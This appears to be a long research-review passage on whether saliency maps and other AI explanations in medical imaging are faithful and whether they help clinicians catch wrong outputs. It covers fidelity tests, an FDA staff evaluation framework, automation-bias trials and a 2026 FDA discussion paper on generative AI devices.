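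Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, gave almost the same picture for a random network as for a trained one. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without any training. Integrated gradients was harder to judge. After the researchers randomized several parts of the network, the pattern of positive and negative values no longer resembled the original, but the outline of a bird was still visible, so someone judging by eye might have accepted the map as genuine.

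*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later showed that the result depends on the task. When an image contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation passed too. Failing the check on one task therefore does not rule out a method for every task. Passing is also weak evidence of fidelity, because it shows only that the map depends on the model's weights. A meaningless pattern of colored dots computed from the weights would also pass.

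### Agreement with radiologists

Another approach is to compare saliency maps with the areas experts would mark. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021; journal version October 2022) did this for seven saliency methods and ten findings. Two radiologists outlined each finding to create a reference, and other radiologists outlined the same findings to provide a human score for comparison. The study measured overlap, which is the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover, and hit rate, which is the share of cases in which the map's strongest point fell inside the reference outline.

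Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods. On average, its overlap was still 26.6 percent lower than the radiologists' (95 percent confidence interval 18.1 to 35.0), and its hit rate was 29.4 percent lower (15.0 to 43.2). The overlap gap was widest for lung lesions, at 76.2 percent. Grad-CAM's overlap was higher than the radiologists' for two findings, atelectasis (collapse of part of the lung) and consolidation (part of the lung filled with fluid).

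The network was excellent at recognizing X-rays that showed medical devices such as tubes, but the map's strongest point was on the device only 36 percent of the time. Saporta and colleagues note that they could not tell whether the method misrepresented the network or the network really used something other than the device. Their benchmark measures agreement with radiologists, so an accurate map of a badly trained network would score poorly on it.

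### How explanations helped expose a COVID-19 shortcut

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the answer in a model's training data but has nothing to do with the disease. In 2020, several groups reported networks that accurately detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt this kind of classifier. The 408 positive images came from journal figures and websites, while more than 112,000 negative images came from a single U.S. hospital. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis.

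The network did well on new images from the same sources but lost half its predictive performance on images from other hospitals. Saliency maps suggested a reason, as they sometimes highlighted the lungs but also often highlighted the edges of the image and the letters that mark a patient's left or right side. The researchers then trained an image generator to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa, and it frequently changed the same letters.

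They confirmed the suspicion by swapping the letters between a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted log odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive image and rose by 13.85 for the negative one, which multiplied the negative patient's predicted odds by about a million. For comparison, they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's log odds as much, and only four raised the negative image's log odds more.

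Testing at other hospitals had already revealed a problem but not its cause. DeGrave and colleagues also found that some potential shortcuts, such as the patient's position, worked in both sets of data, so a model could exploit them and still pass an external test. This is a good reason to examine how a model works as well as how well it performs. But the maps only suggested what to investigate, and the swap provided the direct evidence.

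### Recent tests on medical images

Most recent fidelity tests also change the image and rerun the model. In a deletion test, researchers hide the most strongly colored patches first. If the map is faithful, the model's confidence should drop quickly. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) compared seven saliency methods on a breast MRI classifier and found that the result depends on how the patches are hidden. The table gives the average confidence during deletion for the two best methods. Lower numbers indicate a better map.

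| Order of deletion | Black patches | White patches | Patches at the image's darkest value | Patches removed from the calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |

With black patches, the best maps barely beat a random order, probably because an image full of black squares is unlike the model's training images and disrupts its output wherever the squares are. Removing patches from the calculation instead makes the difference much clearer. Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the test, but the top two methods are never more than 0.01 apart in the table, and their confidence intervals overlap. The results better support the narrower conclusion that a poor choice of test can make good maps look no better than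 random. The classifier labeled only 57 percent of the 116 test images correctly, so the results may not apply to stronger models.

*Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* reports a similar conflict between measures. On one measure for chest X-rays, a random mask did better than Grad-CAM (0.683 versus 0.594), but Grad-CAM did better on another measure and in the researchers' inspection.

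Vision-language models, which answer written questions about an image, have done badly in these tests. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) hid each of 256 squares of a chest X-ray in turn and measured how much this affected the model's answer. They then correlated these effects with the model's attention map, which shows how heavily the model weighted each square. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement. The correlation was −0.098 for Google's MedGemma, and −0.050 and −0.168 for two fine-tuned versions. On a second set of X-rays, it was 0.05 to 0.06. These results suggest that the attention maps indicated little if anything about which squares affected the answer.

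Another model, LLaVA-RAD, had a positive correlation of 0.137, but it gave the same answer without the image 99.1 percent of the time. A map highlighting regions of the X-ray would give the false impression that the model had used the image.

Sadanandan and Behzadan also tested two ordinary X-ray classifiers and report that the classifiers' Grad-CAM maps passed. The contrast with vision-language models is less clear than they suggest, because one classifier's map had 20.9 percent of its color inside the radiologists' outlines, while the best map from a vision-language model had 21.4 percent.

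In *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem that Saporta and colleagues had faced by keeping only cases in which they could show that the model had relied on the region the experts had marked. The model had to answer correctly, change its answer when an image editor removed the finding from that region, and keep its answer when the editor altered the rest of the image. In the 3,940 cases that remained across six models, if a map missed the region, the error was probably in the map.

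None of the 11 existing methods was reliable. In the main set of cases where models answered directly, the best one had an overlap of 39 percent with the marked region. It also covered 99.9 percent of that region, which suggests that it colored nearly the whole image. In a set with smaller findings, the best overlap was 14 percent. The researchers' own method, MedFocus, hides one named part of the chest at a time and measures how much less likely the model's answer becomes. Its overlap was 54 percent in the main set but 15 percent in the set with smaller findings. MedFocus may have had an advantage in the main set, which comes from the same source as its list of chest regions.

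### The framework by FDA researchers

The FDA's 2025 draft advises makers to test explanation features but does not specify how. Four scientists at the agency proposed a set of tests in *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), which appeared as a preprint in June 2025 and in a journal version in January 2026. They demonstrated the tests on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained one lesion, so they knew exactly where each lesion was. They compared two kinds of heatmap for a lesion detector. Eigen CAM shows the main pattern in the network's internal activity, and Ablation CAM switches off parts of the network and records how the output changes.

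| Criterion | What it measures | How to test it | Result of the demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether similar inputs get similar explanations | Add noise, rotate the image or lower the X-ray dose, then compare the maps | Maps changed notably while the detector's accuracy was stable |
| Plausibility | Whether the explanation matches what an expert would give | Measure its overlap or correlation with expert labels or the known lesion | Ablation CAM matched the lesions significantly better |
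| Fidelity | Whether the explanation matches the model's workings | Randomize the weights, remove the highlighted inputs, or try the method on a transparent model | Ablation CAM did better |
| Usefulness | Whether the explanation helps a professional do the task | Compare accuracy or speed with and without it | Not tested |

Lago and colleagues recommend applying the tests in this order so that makers do not use clinicians' time on explanations that fail the tests that need fewer resources. They also provide a scorecard for describing the method, its purpose, its limits and its results. They set no pass marks, because they expect the right thresholds to differ between applications.

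Checking plausibility before fidelity makes sense for an explanation that clinicians will see, but it could cause trouble if a developer used that order to look for faults. In the COVID-19 study, the most valuable maps were the ones that highlighted the letters at the edge of the X-ray, and they would have failed the plausibility check. Lago and colleagues recognize that an implausible map can faithfully show what a flawed model did, and say that makers should evaluate plausibility and fidelity separately.

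One of their examples of fidelity is also debatable. After they removed the most highlighted area from an image, the heatmap changed a great deal but the detector's prediction did not, and they took this as a sign of higher fidelity. In a deletion test, an unchanged prediction would count against the heatmap, because the heatmap had marked the removed area as the most important.

The framework has no regulatory standing of its own. *Evaluating Explainability* (2026), its published version, is a research article by staff at the FDA's Office of Science and Engineering Laboratories. The agency has not issued the framework as guidance, even in draft, and does not appear to have adopted it elsewhere. A manufacturer could still use its tests to support a claim about an explanation feature, and a reviewer could judge those tests on their merits.

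MedTech Intelligence's *If Your AI Can't Explain Itself, Can FDA Authorize It?* argues that the machine learning principles, the rules on change control plans and international advice on clinical evaluation together already amount to a standard, even without a separate guidance document. These documents may encourage makers to understand their models, but the machine learning principles are not binding and do not set a minimum level of fidelity.

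### Should regulators fix the explanation method?

Elangovan and Ting (2026) go further than Lago and colleagues in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*. They argue as follows:

1. Different methods calculate different things, so each may produce its own map of the same prediction.
2. A map's stability therefore depends on the method as well as the model.
3. A stability result for one method doesn't carry over to another.
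4. A maker that claims explainability should therefore name its method in the submission, and test again if it changes the method.

The evidence comes from three networks that sorted chest X-rays into five groups. The researchers made maps at an early and a late stage of training and measured the overlap between the two, using only images that all three networks classified correctly at both stages. With the LayerCAM method, InceptionV3 looked more stable than DenseNet201 (an overlap of 0.777 versus 0.699), but with Grad-CAM++, DenseNet201 looked more stable (0.690 versus 0.643).

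This reversal is less reliable than it looks because it depends on tuberculosis. The averages give rare conditions extra weight, so tuberculosis makes up 53 percent of each score but only 4 percent of the test images. Without tuberculosis, the published figures put DenseNet201 slightly ahead under LayerCAM as well, by about 0.79 to 0.78. In four of the five groups, the same network leads under both methods. In their appendix, Elangovan and Ting compare the images directly and call the LayerCAM difference between the two networks negligible.

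The experiment also compares two stages of training. A network may learn to use different features between those stages, and a faithful map should then change. A hospital would be more interested in whether maps from the finished device are stable and accurate. The two methods are also closely related, so the study provides little evidence about how Shapley values or deletion-based maps would compare.

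Despite these problems, the choice of method clearly affected the result. For COVID-19 images, InceptionV3's overlap was 0.720 under one method and 0.404 under the other. Poolpol and colleagues also found that their two best methods produced noticeably different maps for patients without a lesion. If a maker replaced one method with another after authorization, clinicians would see maps that nobody had tested, even though the predictions were the same. Asking makers to name the method and retest after a change is therefore reasonable and would take little effort.

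Elangovan and Ting overstate the legal basis for their proposal. They write that the FDA's August 2025 guidance on change control plans requires explainability in proportion to risk, but guidance cannot create such a requirement. Locking in an explanation method would also not make it faithful, because a regulator could lock in a map that fails every test above, and the map would remain just as misleading for every patient.

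### Finding faults and explaining one patient's result

How much fidelity an explanation needs depends on who uses it. A developer can look at hundreds of maps, notice that many highlight the same letter, and then alter the letter to see whether the output changes. A wrong map wastes some time, but the experiment will usually expose the mistake. Imperfect methods can therefore help developers find shortcuts, although a lack of suspicious maps does not show that a model has none.

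A clinician who sees one saliency map for one patient usually cannot check it by hiding part of the image and rerunning the model. Even if the method is faithful on average, that map may be one of its failures. Saporta's team drew a similar distinction, concluding that saliency maps are "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions", according to Ridley in *Solving the 'black box'*.

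Researchers who develop imaging AI seldom report on either use. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*, a 2026 review, covered 20 studies. Fifteen did not mention explanation, three used it only during development, and two showed explanations to users. None tested whether users understood them. Explanations may be more common in authorized products for interpreting images. Elangovan and Ting cite a review of 104 such products in which 37 percent provided explanations, compared with 3.5 percent in Salih and colleagues' audit of public summaries for all kinds of AI device.

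DeGrave and colleagues concluded that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for using such models in clinics. Their study supports requiring developers to look for shortcuts before release, but it offers no evidence that showing a map with each patient's result would make that result safer.

### Interpretable models as an alternative

Developers can also avoid post hoc explanations altogether. *Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) recommends choosing an interpretable model whenever one performs well enough, a position the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has long defended. Such a model has no fidelity problem because the explanation is the same calculation that produced the output.

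For example, the maker of the two-input risk score could print the four possible risks (4, 8, 12 and 40 percent) beside the patient's result. A clinician would then see that the two signs together carry a much higher risk than either alone, which the Shapley values did not show.

The approach is harder to apply to images, because a single pixel means nothing to a clinician. Developers can divide the task into medically meaningful steps, as IDx did with its separate lesion detectors for the retina. A person might then follow how the software combines the detectors' outputs, but each detector is itself a trained model that may respond to the wrong thing. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes an image classifier designed so that people could interpret it patch by patch, and still applies the randomization check to its maps. The maps changed considerably, as they should, but that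 check alone cannot show that the highlighted patches were the ones that mattered to the classification.

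## Usefulness: whether explanations help clinicians catch wrong outputs

Even an explanation that exactly matches a model's calculation does nothing for the patient if it doesn't change the clinician's decision. Most current AI devices leave the final decision to a clinician, so their safety depends partly on the clinician noticing the model's mistakes. Both this arrangement and the legal notion of independent review rest on the claim that clinicians who see the reasons for an output will follow correct advice and reject incorrect advice.

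Usefulness is the last test in the framework by FDA scientists Lago and colleagues, who write that only studies with medical professionals can assess it. Several research groups have run such studies, but few of those studies support the claim that explanations help clinicians catch wrong outputs.

### Appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is correct and overriding it when it is wrong. A clinician who follows wrong advice relies on it too much, and one who dismisses correct advice relies on it too little. In its decision support guidance, the FDA divides the errors that automation bias causes into errors of commission, where the user follows incorrect advice, and errors of omission, where the user fails to act because nothing prompted them. For example, a radiologist makes an error of commission by ordering a biopsy of a harmless spot because the software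 marked it, and an error of omission by missing a tumor that the software left unmarked.

Average accuracy can hide both kinds of error. In the invented example below, clinicians judge 1,000 cases with the help of a model that is right in 900 of them.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions when the model is right (900 cases) | 810 (90%) | 873 (97%) |
| Correct decisions when the model is wrong (100 cases) | 60 (60%) | 35 (35%) |
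| All correct decisions | 870 (87.0%) | 908 (90.8%) |

With the explanation, clinicians make the wrong decision in 65 of the 100 cases where the model is wrong, up from 40. They have become more willing to follow the model's advice but no better at judging it. If a trial reported only the bottom row, the explanation would look like a success.

The benefit also depends on the model's accuracy. The explanation raises clinicians' accuracy by 7 percentage points when the model is right and lowers it by 25 when the model is wrong, so it raises the average only if the model is right in more than 25/32, or about 78 percent, of cases. Below that threshold, the explanation does more harm as the model makes more errors, which is also when clinicians most need to notice them. If new equipment at a hospital reduced the model's accuracy to 70 percent, for example, the explanation would lower the clinicians'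 accuracy from 81.0 to 78.4 percent.

A useful experiment therefore has to include wrong advice and report those cases separately, which many do not. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only correct advice, so its favorable result cannot show whether explanations help people reject errors. Other researchers measure trust or use, which can rise for wrong advice as well as right. In *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust*, a systematic review, four of seven medical imaging studies linked explanations with greater trust. *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust* tested whether radiologists use advice more often when it comes with an explanation.

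### Biased models with and without heatmaps

The best-known test of the claim is a randomized experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan, which ran from April 2022 to January 2023. In it, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 states read cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. They estimated how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. They judged two cases without a model's predictions and six with them.

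For three of those six cases, the team used models it had deliberately biased. One rated pneumonia as highly likely in patients aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. About half the participants, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps of the X-ray regions behind the predictions. The table shows how accuracy changed from the unaided 73.0 percent, in percentage points with 95 percent confidence intervals.

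| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased models, heatmaps improved accuracy by 2.3 points (interval −2.7 to 7.2), a result consistent with a modest benefit or a small harm. The experiment gives little support to the idea that heatmaps make a biased model safe, because clinicians who saw them were still clearly less accurate than they had been with no model.

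Poor fidelity does not easily explain this result, because some of the heatmaps pointed to irrelevant features such as low bone density, which is a sign of old age, not pneumonia. To benefit, a clinician had to notice that the heatmap highlighted the wrong area, work out what that implied about the model, and then discount the prediction.

### Boxes, example images and trust

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the University of Maryland compared two types of explanation in 2022. In their study, 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated assistant. The advice was correct for six X-rays and wrong for two. Some participants saw a box around the part of the image that supposedly supported the advice, while others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis for comparison.

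Boxes helped physicians accept correct advice more than example images did, but there was no sign that they helped physicians reject wrong advice. When the advice was correct, physicians who saw boxes made the right diagnosis in 92.8 percent of readings, compared with 85.3 percent for those who saw example images (adjusted P < 0.001). When the advice was wrong, the figures were 23.6 and 26.1 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.39).

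Physicians also spent less time on advice that came with a box, about 19 seconds instead of 23. The researchers combined speed and agreement into a measure of "simple trust", meaning reliance without verification. Boxes increased simple trust whether the advice was right or wrong, although physicians rated the two types of explanation as about equally useful. This pattern resembles the invented example, but the study had too few readings with wrong advice to show that boxes did harm. It also had no group without explanations, so it cannot show whether either type was better than none.

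One case shows how strongly an error of omission can affect physicians' diagnoses. The patient had a hiatus hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up into the chest. When the assistant correctly identified the hernia, 149 of 170 physicians diagnosed it, compared with only 10 of 48 when it reported a normal X-ray.

### Wrong suggestions in mammography

Dratsch and colleagues measured automation bias when AI suggestions came without explanations. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a narrative review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes their experiment as the clearest estimate of the effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, after seeing suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

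| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was right less than half the time after a wrong suggestion. The 37-point drop is much larger than any benefit the Michigan heatmaps could plausibly have had. An explanation that improved judgment by two or three points would offset little of that drop.

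### Language models that give their reasons

A language model explains its output in sentences, which physicians can read more easily than a colored map. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested whether the form of the explanation matters. They gave 101 U.S. radiologists 20 cases each, with a short history and at least one CT or MRI image, and asked for a diagnosis in free text. One group worked without a language model. The other three received GPT-4's output as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, as a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or as step-by-step reasoning toward one diagnosis. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

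Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate. They outperformed the group without AI by 12.2 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2), the group with the list by 9.7 points (3.2 to 16.3), and the group with a plain diagnosis by 7.2 points (0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify GPT-4's errors.

The result is among the best evidence in favor of explanations, but the step-by-step group also received better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80 percent of cases when it reasoned step by step, 75 percent when it gave a plain diagnosis, and 65 percent for the first item on its list. A regression that adjusted for this difference still favored step-by-step reasoning. Spitzer and colleagues then looked only at cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong. Accuracy there was 94.0 percent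 with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8 percent with the list, and 89.6 percent with the plain diagnosis, and the reasoning had no significant effect. They point out that this analysis leaves out cases where the advice made the most difference.

The researchers also recorded how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4, which is a more direct test of appropriate reliance.

| GPT-4's output | Plain diagnosis | List of five (first item) | Step-by-step reasoning |
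|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis, right explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right diagnosis, wrong explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong diagnosis, right explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such cases |
| Wrong diagnosis, wrong explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists rejected wrong diagnoses far more often with step-by-step reasoning than with the list. But they rejected them about as often when GPT-4 gave almost no reasons, so the detailed reasoning did not visibly help them catch more errors. They were also slightly more likely to accept a correct diagnosis when the steps behind it were wrong, which suggests they were not checking the steps.

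A simpler reading of the table is that step-by-step reasoning made correct advice more persuasive, while the list of five options did harm. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the list may have discouraged radiologists from thinking of other options. But these comparisons are rough, because GPT-4 erred on different cases in each format, and on only four of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step.

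### Physicians given flawed advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial, run in Pakistan between June and August 2025, in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and the other half could consult recommendations into which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases. Everyone could also use conventional references, and nobody had to use the AI. About 70 percent used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

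Blinded physicians scored each participant's list of possible diagnoses, supporting and opposing evidence, and proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9 percent with unaltered advice and 73.3 percent with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the leading diagnosis alone, the adjusted difference was 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6). The flawed-advice results include three cases with no inserted errors. If scores on those cases were the same in both conditions, the loss on the flawed cases was about twice as large, at 28 points overall and 37 points for the leading diagnosis.

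In the trial, the freedom to ignore AI and a course on its weaknesses did not prevent substantial harm. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course reduced the harm. It also does not show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) did include unaided physicians. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, whose conditions the researchers chose for being hard to diagnose. In randomly selected consultations, an AI assistant listened to the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses with brief reasons. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses per consultation, and these included the correct one in 62.3 percent of unaided consultations and 74.6 percent of assisted ones, an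 adjusted difference of 12.3 percentage points (2.7 to 22.6).

The assistant also generated suggestions during the unaided consultations but did not display them, so the researchers could see how often doctors would make its mistakes on their own. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis agreed with it in 55.8 percent of assisted consultations and 38.8 percent of unaided ones. The odds ratio was 2.08, with an interval from 0.89 to 5.19. Because the interval includes 1, the difference could be due to chance.

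The hidden suggestions are a valuable control because much of the agreement with wrong advice was coincidence. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with breast imaging residents, counted any answer that matched the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias. By that method, all of the 55.8 percent agreement in the Spanish study would count as automation bias, although the visible advice accounted for only about 17 percentage points of it.

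The Spanish study lists Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, as the affiliation of at least one author. The unaided doctors could not look anything up, so the 12-point gain may overstate the benefit over normal practice. Every displayed suggestion came with reasons, so the study cannot show what the reasons added. This study and the Pakistani trial both used versions of GPT-4o, an older model. Newer models make different and probably fewer mistakes, but that doesn't mean physicians have become better at spotting them.

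### Why the results conflict

Some experiments find that explanations improve decisions. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists examined 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions with AI advice. Those who received explanations averaged 83.8 percent balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to people with and without lesions. Those who received only the prediction averaged 79.1 percent, 4.7 points lower (1.1 to 8.3). Both groups detected 90.4 percent of the disease, so the explanations seem to have reduced false alarms without helping radiologists find more lesions.

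In a study with a less favorable result, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans without AI, then with its predictions, and finally with saliency maps as well. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 percent with the predictions and to 88.5 percent with the maps, which was not a significant further improvement. Studies conflict partly because they make different comparisons. Without the predictions-only stage, the whole gain could have appeared to come from the maps.

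The explanation also has to give users something they can check. A radiologist can directly judge the spot marked by a box around a suspected lung lesion, but a heatmap over bone leaves the user to infer what is wrong with the model. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, radiologists were interviewed about several kinds of explanation for software that classifies how far a cancer has spread. They reported that one kind let them verify individual lesions and find errors, but not assess the logic behind the overall classification. Interviews are weak evidence of accuracy, but these suggest why an explanation might expose one type of mistake but not another. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to software more when its output is harder to verify.

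Explanations may also help some users more than others. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, people without medical training read radiology reports. On some tasks where both they and the AI had been wrong, they switched to the correct answer after seeing the explanation of the AI's prediction. Advocates of explanation hope for this effect, but lay readers may have had more to learn from an explanation than a radiologist would.

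*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports a pilot study in which participants, mostly nurses, accepted half of the incorrect recommendations even though they reported less trust in them. It contrasts this result with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI overall and more on correct than incorrect advice. As specialists, the dermatologists could judge the images themselves.

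### Stated uncertainty

Software can also display how likely each output is to be wrong. Users can then see which outputs to check more closely without having to understand the model's reasoning. Suppose a model gives 100 outputs, 80 with 95 percent confidence and 20 with 60 percent confidence, and these figures are accurate. About four outputs in the first group and eight in the second will be wrong. A clinician who carefully checks only the 20 less certain outputs will examine about two-thirds of the errors.

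The Johns Hopkins and Maryland experiment displayed a random confidence level, from 65 to 94 percent, with each piece of advice, so wrong advice could look as certain as correct advice. When the advice was correct, boxes helped non-radiologists only if the stated confidence was high, and radiologists only if it was low. This shows that physicians respond to confidence levels, but the experiment did not test whether accurate levels would help them reject wrong advice. Even levels that are generally accurate can fail if the model has learned a shortcut, because it may then assign high confidence to wrong outputs.

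### Making a judgment before seeing the advice

A second possibility is to have clinicians record their own diagnosis before the software shows its answer. Just looking at the case first does not seem to be enough. Physicians in the Johns Hopkins and Maryland experiment had to open each X-ray before they saw any advice, but they did not have to record a diagnosis. When the advice was wrong, they were right only about a quarter of the time.

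Recording a first judgment may also make people too attached to it. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* compared examiners' decisions before and after AI advice on Barrett's esophagus, a change in the lining of the food pipe that can lead to cancer. In 16 percent of cases, examiners disregarded correct advice and gave a wrong diagnosis. They changed a wrong diagnosis to a right one after correct advice in only about 8 percent. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, warns of both automation bias and this tendency to reject useful information from software.

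Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy when physicians saw them before forming a first hypothesis, but helped little afterward. Delaying the advice could therefore protect clinicians from wrong suggestions but also reduce the benefit of correct ones. To measure that trade-off, researchers would have to randomly assign clinicians either to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the advice or to see it immediately, and report results separately for correct and incorrect advice.

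### Training and experience

The evidence for training is weak. The Pakistani trial cannot isolate the effect of training. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a separate trial, cannot either, because all 60 participants had received AI training.

There is stronger evidence that expertise in the medical task itself helps clinicians catch wrong outputs. It includes the mammography results and *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, which tested nine readers on brain scans, some of which the AI had wrongly marked as showing an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery). Inexperienced readers judged those scans normal in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers judged them normal in 19 of 30 readings both times. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of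 artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, also found that experts and people with more confidence in their own judgment were less likely to follow wrong advice. However, inexperienced clinicians may be the ones a hospital most wants to help with AI. In the Barrett's esophagus study, non-experts were more likely than experts to correct a mistake after seeing correct advice.

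Clinicians may not notice that a tool is faulty even after they have used it. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked physicians to treat fictitious patients whom an AI system had labeled as highly or weakly sensitive to a drug. The labels were wrong, because all the patients were equally sensitive. The physicians saw the result of each treatment, so they could have discovered this, but they struggled to learn from results that contradicted the AI.

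### From written cases to clinical work

Nearly all of this evidence comes from vignettes, which are written or simulated cases. Researchers know the correct answer to each vignette and can deliberately give physicians wrong advice, which would be unethical with real patients. By randomly assigning participants to different displays, they can also test whether a particular display changes decisions.

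The size of the effect in a hospital is much harder to predict. Errors are common in these experiments because researchers need enough of them to study. The advice was wrong, or came from a biased model, in half the AI-assisted cases in Michigan, in up to half the cases in the Pakistani trial's flawed arm, and in 12 of the last 40 mammograms. A clinician who sees one error a month may become less alert than a participant who sees several in an hour. But that clinician can examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague, and has a stronger reason to be careful.

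One randomized trial in real clinics was more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* examined whether receiving a chatbot's assessment changed the notes physicians wrote. A classification analysis barely distinguished the notes of physicians who received the assessment from those of physicians who did not (P = 0.81), and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. They regard this as compelling evidence that physicians did not simply adopt the chatbot's output. But the analysis compared whole groups of notes and did not separately examine the cases in which the chatbot was wrong. The two groups could have looked similar even if physicians had followed a few serious errors among many sound assessments.

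## Competence: how the FDA may evaluate generative AI devices

Most of the devices described so far return one of a few kinds of output, such as a probability or a referral, but a generative device can accept almost anything a user types and write almost anything in reply. On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on how it might evaluate such devices, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The FDA describes the paper as a request for early input. It is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no change in policy, and does not set out what evidence the FDA expects in future submissions. The FDA also leaves open whether current law would permit the approaches it discusses.

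Formal policy may be months or years away, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The law firm points out that the FDA published its 2019 discussion paper on AI devices years before the main guidance documents.

### Why ordinary sampling falls short

Suppose a company makes an app that chats with people who have chest pain and tells them whether to go to an emergency department. The company would usually test it by comparing its outputs with the right answers on a representative sample of cases.

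No such test is exhaustive, even for simpler software. The IDx-DR trial covered 819 of the millions of people with diabetes. Its results are still some evidence of how the software will perform on other patients, because it always receives the same kind of photograph from the same kind of camera and returns one of a few outputs.

Conversations vary much more. If a patient reports ten facts, each either present or absent, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations. The patient can mention them in 3,628,800 different orders, which makes about 3.7 billion conversations before any difference in wording. Most of these differences shouldn't affect the advice, but a tester cannot assume that they don't. The FDA writes that for generative devices "the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large" for traditional testing to be practical (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on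 framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

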